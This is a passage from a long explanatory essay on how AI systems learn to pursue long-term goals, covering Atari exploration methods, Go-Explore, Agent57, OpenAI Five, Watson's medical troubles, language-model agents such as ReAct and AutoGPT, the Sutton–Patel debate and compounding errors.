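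That figure greatly overstates the difficulty, because many different sequences reach the key. Several of the 18 actions usually have the same effect, the explorer can often wait without harm, and a step to the left undoes a step to the right. If a third of the actions would work at each point, the chance rises to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and if half would work, to about one in a billion. But the network made only about 50 million decisions in training, or fewer than two million stretches of 30, so even at one in a billion the odds against a single success would be more than 600 to one. A real route to the key also takes longer than two seconds, and one success would not be enough to learn from.

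### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to pay the program for seeing something new. In a small maze it could count its visits to each square and collect a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. Counting fails on Atari because the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate from a model that predicts how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before seeing it and ρ′ immediately afterwards, the estimated count is

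N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and N is large. If the model only counts frames, the formula gives the true count. For example, a screen that made up 2 of the first 100 frames has probability 2/100 before it next appears and 3/101 afterwards, which gives N = 2. A better model also generalises across similar screens, so a room does not count as new every time the skull moves.

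The program then received an extra reward of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) at each step, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 after a hundred sightings. Bellemare and colleagues also mixed the actual total reward from each game into the training targets, which lets a late reward affect early actions without passing through every step in between. Within 50 million frames, or about ten days' worth of play, their agent regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. An agent without the bonus explored far less of the temple, so the bonus accounts for much of this progress.

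Rewarding an agent for novelty can conflict with its task. Badia and colleagues showed this in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Picking up the coin earned a point and ended the episode. With a large enough novelty bonus, the best strategy was to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares. An agent that tried to learn both strategies in one network became worse at fetching the coin as the bonus grew.

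Bonuses also run out, so an agent may explore the start of two corridors, use up the novelty of both entrances and never return to the unexplored part of either. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. In a related failure they call derailment, random actions stop the agent from getting back to a promising place. If a tenth of its actions are random, the chance of 100 decisions in a row without a random action is only about 3 in 100,000, and in Montezuma's Revenge a single wrong step can be fatal. Seven years after Bellemare and colleagues' paper, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledged that exploration by counting was still not the dominant approach in practice.

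### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019), from researchers at Uber, introduced a program that deals with both failures by keeping a list of places it has reached. Ecoffet and colleagues developed it further. The program shrinks each screen until similar ones look identical and treats every distinct result as a cell. For each cell it stores the best route found so far and a copy of the game at that point. It then picks a cell, usually one it has seldom visited, loads the saved game, takes up to 100 random actions and adds any new cells to the list.

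A program that can save its position in a game needs far fewer attempts to reach a distant reward by chance, because the attempts for each stretch add up instead of multiplying. In the case above, a third of the actions would work at each of 30 steps. A program that always starts from the beginning needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ attempts on average. If it can save its position after every ten steps, it needs about 59,000 attempts for each stretch, or 177,000 in all.

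This search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second stage turns this list into a policy that can cope with variation. The program practises from a point near the end of a successful route, and once it does well there, it starts from progressively earlier points. This also makes credit assignment easier, because the reward is never far from the part the program is learning.

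Ecoffet and colleagues tested the resulting policies in games that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 43,791, compared with a previous best of 11,618 under the same conditions. When they defined the cells by the explorer's location, level and keys instead of by shrunken screens, the average rose to 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

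Go-Explore had to save and reload the game at will, which is impossible in the physical world. It also needed 2 billion frames of exploration and 10 billion of practice, the equivalent of more than six years of continuous play. A variant learned to travel back to each cell instead of reloading saved games, and it still averaged 97,728 points. However, it relied on small hand-written programs that read the explorer's position and keys off the screen.

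The same researchers also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on the correct shelf. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and adding a novelty bonus did not help. Go-Explore learned the task in 99% of runs. Its success was therefore not limited to Atari games. But the arm was also simulated, so the program could restore it to any earlier position.

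### Fewer, larger decisions

In the variant that travelled back to its cells, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the agent the next cell on the route as its target, then the one after that, with a small reward for reaching each. They had found that aiming directly at a distant cell worked badly. Splitting a long task into shorter ones is the idea behind hierarchical reinforcement learning, which is much older than the deep Q-network.

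A program that makes 15 decisions a second needs a discount factor of about 0.999999998 to look one year ahead. If it made one decision a day and left the details to lower-level skills, it would need only 0.997, which ordinary methods can handle.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the best-known version in 1999. They defined an option as a skill, such as climbing down a ladder, with three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The program learns the value of choosing an option much as it learns the value of an action. If an option runs for k steps, the Q-learning target becomes the discounted reward collected along the way plus γᵏ times the best value in the state where the option ends. A single update can then pass information about a late reward back across all k steps.

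Options also help with exploration. An agent that makes five random choices among ten useful options has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one particular sequence, which might take it across a whole room. Options don't lengthen the horizon on their own, because the factor γᵏ discounts a reward a minute away as heavily as before. Designers still have to raise the discount factor or apply it once per option.

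The harder problem is finding the options. In 2016 Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues built a two-level version of the deep Q-network for Montezuma's Revenge. The upper level chose an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, and the lower level learned to reach it. The program learned to collect the key, but the researchers had effectively told it which subgoals to consider by supplying the software that picked out objects. A year later, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup showed how a program could learn options from reward alone. These options tended to shrink to single steps, which removes their advantage, unless the researchers added a term to keep them long.

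### Longer horizons through more play

Some systems lengthened the horizon without hierarchy. DeepMind's Agent57 and OpenAI's Dota player both used discount factors very close to 1 and overcame much of the resulting noise with an enormous amount of training.

According to DeepMind (2020), deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed at four Atari games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Specialised exploration methods had in fact passed the human average at Montezuma's Revenge, but no single algorithm did well on every game. Agent57 was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. It learned 32 policies together, each with its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight on novelty. Before each game, a simple program chose one based on their recent scores. In some games it began with short horizons and a large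 novelty bonus and later moved to longer horizons, while at Skiing it soon settled on the longest horizon. Agent57 also used separate networks for the game's reward and the novelty bonus, which fixed the problem with the coin.

Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to do so at Skiing. That is about 41 years of continuous play to learn one short ski run, and Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor and the noise that came with it. Their tests were also easier than Go-Explore's, because the games never repeated an action at random. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that needed far less play. It scored about 733,000 at the tank game Battle Zone after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 19,000 after a billion and 869,000 after 90 billion. MEME's 200 million frames are the same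 38 days of play that the deep Q-network had received in 2015. Much of Agent57's long training was therefore due to inefficient learning and not to the long horizon itself.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes some 20,000 decisions. OpenAI (2018) raised the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions a second, this lengthened the half-life of a reward (the delay that halves its weight) from 46 seconds to five minutes. The half-life is about 70% of the effective horizon, so the new horizon was about seven minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a still higher discount factor, with a horizon of 14 minutes.

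| System | Discount factor | Decisions per second | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, 2015 | 0.99 | 15 | 7 seconds | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI Five, before the increase | 0.998 | 7.5 | 67 seconds | 0.41 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 0.9997 | 7.5 | 7 minutes | 0.87 |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 0.99984 | 7.5 | 14 minutes | 0.93 |
| Agent57, longest setting | 0.9999 | 15 | 11 minutes | 0.91 |

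An agent may have a high discount factor without making use of it. To test this, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a skilled version of their agent with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with several different horizons. Versions with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. This is good evidence that training could connect actions with results several minutes later, at least in an agent that already played well.

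It did so even though backpropagation reached back through only 16 steps at a time, or 2.1 seconds of play. This was possible because the network also estimated how well the rest of the match would go, and an action that improved this estimate earned credit immediately. OpenAI also needed the estimate because it could not wait for matches to end before training on them. A match could take up to two hours, and by then the policy that had started it was thousands of updates out of date, so training on that policy's data was often useless or harmful. OpenAI therefore sent the data off for training after every 34 seconds of play.

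In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, though this figure includes the many games human players abandoned. OpenAI had expected learning over long horizons to require a fundamental advance, such as hierarchical learning, but concluded that researchers had underrated the existing algorithms. The result supports that conclusion for a game with a fast simulator and frequent rewards.

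OpenAI Five received rewards throughout a match for gold, kills and other signs of progress, which people had chosen using their knowledge of the game. In a simpler one-on-one version, OpenAI based the reward only on whether the agent won or lost. The agent still reached a semi-professional level, but it learned about ten times more slowly and ended up weaker than the agent with the fuller reward. For the main system, people also wrote the rules for buying items and limited the game to 17 heroes instead of the usual 117.

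The largest requirement was experience. In 2018 the system played 180 years' worth of Dota against itself each day, or about two million full-length matches. The final version trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. At the 2018 rate, that would be more than 30,000 years of play.

This approach becomes much less practical as tasks get longer. Vaccine developers may wait ten years to learn whether a vaccine works, and no simulator can run the whole project millions of times. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the final result but does not supply more results to learn from. People manage with far fewer attempts, partly because they bring knowledge from elsewhere. Someone who has never played Montezuma's Revenge already knows what a ladder is for and that a key probably opens a door. The deep Q-network started every game with random weights and had to discover such things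 by trial and error. Later, reinforcement learning on language models could also draw on prior knowledge, which the models had gained in pretraining.

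## Knowledge that carries over from one task to another

Someone who decides to open a bakery within two years will have to read a lease, choose an oven, pass a hygiene inspection and perhaps replace a builder who goes bankrupt. Most of these things happen only once. The baker can't practise them beforehand, or even list them all, because each depends on how the earlier ones turned out. It helps to know things learned elsewhere, such as what a contract is and why a builder might ask for money in advance.

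A system pursuing a long-term goal in an open world, where things happen that its designers never listed, usually needs knowledge that carries over from one task to another. NELL could do without much of this knowledge because its task never changed, and Remote Agent could because its rules described the one spacecraft it controlled. When IBM tried to move Watson from a quiz show to cancer care, it found that a system's success at one task could be of little help with another.

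### Watson in medicine

Soon after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM announced that it would make the system available for medicine. Watson had searched some 200 million pages of text to play, an ability that seemed useful to doctors, who cannot keep up with their own journals. But IBM had tuned that version for that one game, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015), and each of the first medical partners worked with IBM on a Watson of its own.

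A physician who helped to train Watson described adapting it to medicine in slides that NIST, the American standards agency, keeps online. Engineers kept the general design but replaced much of what ran inside it. They had to load medical textbooks and journals, retrain the ranking model on medical questions with known answers, and write new programs to analyse questions, propose answers and score the evidence.

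One source of training questions was Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for physicians similar in form to *Jeopardy!* A typical question lists a few symptoms and asks for the name of the syndrome. A hospital patient's medical record, by contrast, can run to hundreds of pages. According to the slides, doctors filled these records with inconsistent abbreviations and text pasted from earlier notes, and rarely deleted problems that had gone away.

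Ferrucci and Brown (2012) reported in *AdaptWatson* that Watson had more than 100 core components, and that adapting it to a new field required "inventing new technologies" for problems with no straightforward solution. They expected this research to taper off as the components accumulated.

It had not tapered off much by 2017, when the health news site STAT investigated Watson for Oncology, a product that recommends cancer treatments. Scientific American republished the investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had told the system which treatment to recommend for each kind of patient. Watson searched the medical literature only for background reading to accompany their advice. After nearly six years it covered seven types of cancer. During that time, one research presentation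 changed the treatment of advanced lung cancer around the world within a week. A doctor could read the new guidance and apply it the next day, but Watson's trainers had to add new literature and cases.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the product. Its agreement with doctors' decisions or guidelines ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and where the recommended treatments were hard to get. Much simpler programs that followed decision trees drawn from clinical guidelines generally agreed with doctors more often. Agreement is a limited measure, because a program that always agreed with doctors would also repeat their mistakes.

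MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent more than three years on a separate Watson project before shelving it. A University of Texas audit put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review. The medical marketing magazine MM+M reports that by 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson.

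Some of this had little to do with Watson's design. The Texas project suffered from delays and alleged mismanagement, and untidy records would have hampered any program of the time. But these problems do not easily explain the rate of about one cancer a year, which suggests that little carried over even from one cancer to the next. IBM had adapted the same design to TREC's questions in weeks, probably because those were also short questions with answers somewhere in a stored text.

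### Predicting the next word

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge before anyone decides what to use it for. In a language model, the training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) · [ ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(n) ]

where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. Suppose that a text reads "The oven would not light, so she checked the", and the model gives "gas" a probability of 0.4 and "wine" 0.0001. If the next word is "gas", it adds 0.9 to the sum. If it is "wine", it adds 9.2. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights as it did in AlexNet.

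The text itself supplies the correct answers, so people don't have to label it as they had labeled the images for AlexNet. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could therefore train on about 300 billion tokens. Training on this scale also depended on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

A model can use grammar alone to predict that a noun probably follows "checked the", but to predict that the noun is "oven", its weights have to capture something about ovens. The same weights must also help to predict recipes, leases, court judgments and computer code, so whatever they capture from one kind of text is available for the others. When GPT-3 received a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it usually continued with the French translation of that word, even though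 its weights did not change and nobody had built a translation component.

GPT-3 was still awkward to use, because it continued text instead of doing what the user asked. A question might lead to more questions, as on an exam paper. The usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

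P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The larger model almost certainly contained more knowledge, so a lack of knowledge was not what had limited its usefulness.

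The important change for long-term goals was in how people set an objective. AlexNet and the Atari player needed a new training run for each new objective, whereas people can give an instruction-following model a new objective in a sentence, even if nobody thought of that objective during training.

### Acting in a loop

A model that only writes text can still act by writing commands for other software to carry out. *ReAct* (2022), short for "reason and act", turned this into a general method. The model receives a task and a few worked examples. It then writes a thought, which is a line or two about what to do next, followed by an action, such as a search. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model reads the whole text again and continues.

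Suppose a model that can search Wikipedia is asked whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born before Lego was founded. Without being told which articles to look up or in what order, it might write that it first needs the architect's name, then search for the opera house and find that he was Jørn Utzon. A second search gives Utzon's birth year, 1918, and a third gives Lego's founding year, 1932, so the model issues the command that ends the task, with the answer "yes".

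*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which applies the method to 3D printing, describes the loop formally. At each step the model chooses its next action from the context, which contains the original task and all the earlier actions and observations. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and so affects the choice of action. Keeping this text in the context gives the system a simple form of persistence, as long as it all fits in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can consider at once.

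On factual questions, *ReAct* did better than a version that acted without writing thoughts, although combining it with reasoning from memory worked best. In a text-based game about household chores, *ReAct* saw only one or two examples and still succeeded 34 percentage points more often than a program trained by imitation.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such results. In its experiments, success in the household game depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. The written thoughts did not produce the gains, and performance fell when the examples used synonyms or came from a slightly different chore. If so, less knowledge carried over than the scores suggested. Developers later trained models in the loop itself, so the objection applies best to models that had to learn it from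 examples in the prompt.

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, making the loop available outside research labs. A user typed in a role and up to five goals. The program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4, or the weaker GPT-3.5, for a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. It ran the command, sent the result to the model and prompted it again. Software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and calls it repeatedly is known as a scaffold.

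AutoGPT could in principle run for days, but it often repeated searches it had already made, wrote plans for making plans, or got sidetracked. One user gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, saved some notes about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, posted on Twitter, and got no further.

The scaffold was crude, so AutoGPT's record does not prove that the model was the main problem. Running one scaffold with different models gives stronger evidence. Microsoft did this with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents work through a case step by step, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, and a Ukrainian report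 on the same study gives the scores as 83% and 36% (Dmytro Sizov, 2026). Microsoft tried models from at least five companies, and the results suggest that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the scaffold.

OpenAI and others had built those models for general use, not for diagnosis. The test cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose case conferences had also been part of the plan for teaching Watson. Sizov notes that such cases normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, who took no part in the comparison. The comparison also tested only diagnosis, not the choice of cancer treatments. Even so, models with general knowledge had achieved results in medicine that years of fitting components to each disease had not.

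### Rewards that a program can check

Pretraining and human feedback teach a model to produce text that people would write or approve of, but neither tests whether the model's solutions work. Starting in 2024, developers added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

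In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method with its R1 models in January 2025. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Its success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as reinforcing effective patterns of reasoning that nobody programmed in.

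By 2026, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this was the dominant way to build both reasoning models and agents. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the version for agents. A model with weights θ receives a task x and produces a sequence of actions and observations,

τ = (a(1), o(1), …, a(T), o(T))

which is the *ReAct* loop in symbols. A checking program then gives the whole attempt a reward R of 1 or 0, and training looks for the weights with the highest average reward over a set of tasks D:

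J(θ) = E[ R(x, τ) ], with x drawn from D

This is even less feedback than the Atari player received, since nothing before the end of an attempt earns a point. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reached the first reward. A pretrained model starts from a much better position. If a task takes 30 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.9³⁰ of its attempts, or about 4%.

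Four per cent is enough because the model can try the same task many times. In a common method, group relative policy optimization, each attempt i in a group receives the score

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat those from attempts with negative scores. If one attempt in a group of 25 succeeds, it scores about +4.9 and each failure scores about −0.2. If all 25 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a 4% success rate, even a group of 16 has about an even chance of containing a success. As the model improves, successes become more common and it can learn more from later groups.

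The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins an attempt. A model may instead notice that a search has failed and try another, which improves its chances. But whether it can overcome the exploration problem still depends on the length of the task. If a task had 300 steps and any mistake ruined the attempt, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would succeed about twice in 100 trillion attempts. For tasks this long, developers need better models, easier practice tasks or rewards along the way.

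Credit assignment also remains difficult. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that a single final reward gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, including useless and mistaken steps. Its remedy is to express steps in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and reward those that pass. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, reports that training on long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. But one study it covers found that a model could still have the ability to use tools after such a collapse, with formatting errors hiding it. The survey also describes methods that generate new practice tasks from an agent's failures.

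These developments removed much of the work people used to do between setting a goal and reaching it. People had to point Kulkarni's Atari program towards possible subgoals. A current agent can take a one-sentence request to fix a fault in a program, decide to reproduce the fault first, find the responsible file and write a test. It may add or drop subgoals as it learns more. The top-level goal still normally comes from a user or, in training, from the task set D, which *Explorer-Zero* describes as typically curated by people.

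### Whether predicting text can produce goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have goals at all. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting a token does not influence what comes next. In his view, a model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if it acts. It gets no feedback in normal use on whether what it said was right. Without a standard of right and wrong, Sutton argues, it cannot even have prior knowledge, because there is nothing for that knowledge to be about.

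Patel answered in the interview that imitation lets a model get some answers right, and that developers can then train it on experience. This is the reasoning behind the 4% calculation. Sutton agreed that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, but said the empirical world is different because an agent there has to learn the consequences of its actions.

Patel (2025) returned to the argument the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and called imitation learning "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. The comparison makes pretraining look more like reinforcement learning, but it also supports Sutton, because training in one-token episodes never favours a choice for its later effects. Any long-term aims would have to come from somewhere else.

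One possible source is the text, because people wrote much of it while pursuing goals. A model predicts the next line of a repair log better if it represents what the mechanic was trying to fix. Another possible source is later training. An agent that edits a program and runs the tests changes what it observes next, and the reward distinguishes right results from wrong ones. Sutton's objection is therefore strong against pretraining alone but much weaker against agents also trained on checkable results. It still largely holds for projects like the bakery, where no program can check the outcome.

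Sutton also argued from history against starting with human knowledge, saying that methods that rely on it have always eventually lost to methods that learn from experience and computation. His best example is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games. But AlphaZero could play millions of games in a perfect simulator, and even random moves eventually finish a game of Go, usually with a winner to learn from. An agent in an open world has neither advantage. Patel expects both sides to be partly right, with language models reaching human-level general intelligence first and then building successors that follow Sutton's design.

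Some readers questioned whether the goal a system pursues has to be its own. One, commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a blog post about the interview, wrote that an intelligent servant is quite conceivable, much like a biologist who develops a vaccine at an employer's request. Another argued that a system could become intelligent by reducing its prediction errors, without any reward.

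Sutton's proposal does not require a system to invent its most basic goal either. He calls the reward function "arbitrary". The reward might be for winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. But his agent would receive one stream of experience and reward throughout its life and could keep forming new aims from it, whereas a language model agent normally waits for its next request.

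## Small errors over many steps

A long-term goal takes many steps to reach, so even a low error rate per step can make failure likely. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then completes a 100-step task in about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task in about one of every 23,000.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. People rely on repair all the time. For example, a baker who orders the wrong flour can send it back and still open the bakery.

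Both calculations use a constant error rate. The rate may rise, because a mistake can put an agent in a situation it has not learned to handle.

### Imitating an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from records of what an expert did in each situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's actions as the correct answers. But the records cover only the situations the expert got into. A good driver stays in the lane, so the records contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. The program's first mistake therefore takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

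Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε be the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice in the kind of situation the expert encountered, and let T be the number of steps. The chance of a first departure somewhere along the way is at most Tε. After that the program may get everything wrong until the end, which adds up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

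Tε · T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the worst-case bound is 1,000 mistakes, one for every step, so it rules out nothing. If errors had no effect on later steps, the program would make one mistake on average.

An exact figure for one particular case lies between the two. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

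T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

The formula applies to a program whose mistake persists until another mistake cancels it. Similarly, someone who takes a pill every other day and loses track by one day will take it on the wrong days until they lose track by a day again. At an error rate of 0.001 per step, the formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong steps in 100 and 284 in 1,000, so ten times as many steps produce about 60 times as many wrong ones.

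Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first trains on the expert's recordings and then acts by itself. The expert marks the right action for each situation the program got into. These examples join the collection, the program trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, the collection would soon include examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road.

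With DAgger, the extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps T, to about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could always recover at a cost of five, the extra cost over 1,000 steps at an error rate of 0.001 would be about five. If even the expert cannot recover from some mistakes, however, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

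Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A program that only imitated a human player kept falling off, and more laps of training did not help, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data. In Super Mario Bros., a program that only imitated an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the imitator had no examples of getting free.

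DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, which may not always be worth the trouble. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that in the worst case, being able to query the expert gives no advantage over plain imitation.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can often avoid losses that grow with T². Ross and Bagnell had taken the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how low it would get after training on n recordings. They assumed that the program uses the same weights at every step, that it could in principle copy the expert exactly, and that it trains on the logarithmic loss, which is also used in pretraining. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most proportional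 to 1/n, however long the run is. Longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. A departure can still spoil up to T steps, so the total loss grows with T.

In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the possible reward that the imitator lost did not grow as runs got longer. This result does not fully carry over to language models. When the expert may choose differently in the same situation, Foster and colleagues found that the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. People who write text are experts of this kind, since many next words are acceptable. Physical control can be even worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which an error can grow by about 5% at every step until it reaches a ceiling. At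 that rate, it would be more than a hundred times larger after 100 steps.

### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known claim that compounding errors will defeat language models comes from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun presented it in a debate at New York University in March 2023. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

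P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Training can reduce e, but as long as e stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are "doomed".

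The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats the assumptions as something to test by experiment. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

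Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can make the outlook better or worse. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and errs at a rate of 0.002 per token on the rest. The average rate is still 0.001, but half of its 10,000-token answers are now correct, instead of one in 22,000. An error can also make further errors more likely, as it does for an imitator that leaves the expert's path. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong post, quotes a supporter of LeCun who argues that every token a model generates takes it slightly further from the human writing it learned from, so its predictions become less reliable.

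The assumption that errors are irreparable is easier to reject. A model that reasons in writing can write down a wrong result, check it and replace it. A reply quoted in the same post points out that the probability of error then goes up and comes down again, which the formula does not allow. This shows that recovery is possible, but whether it happens often enough to outweigh drift depends on how models behave over long sequences.

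### Carrying out a plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task needed.

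The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect after a correct history but still deteriorated after a faulty one. A likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain another.

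Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That training rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. These models also reasoned afresh on each turn, because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns also helped ordinary models.

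Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even seven numbers, while R1, its reasoning version, could add more than 100. R1 should do worse according to LeCun's formula, because it writes many more tokens before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

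If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

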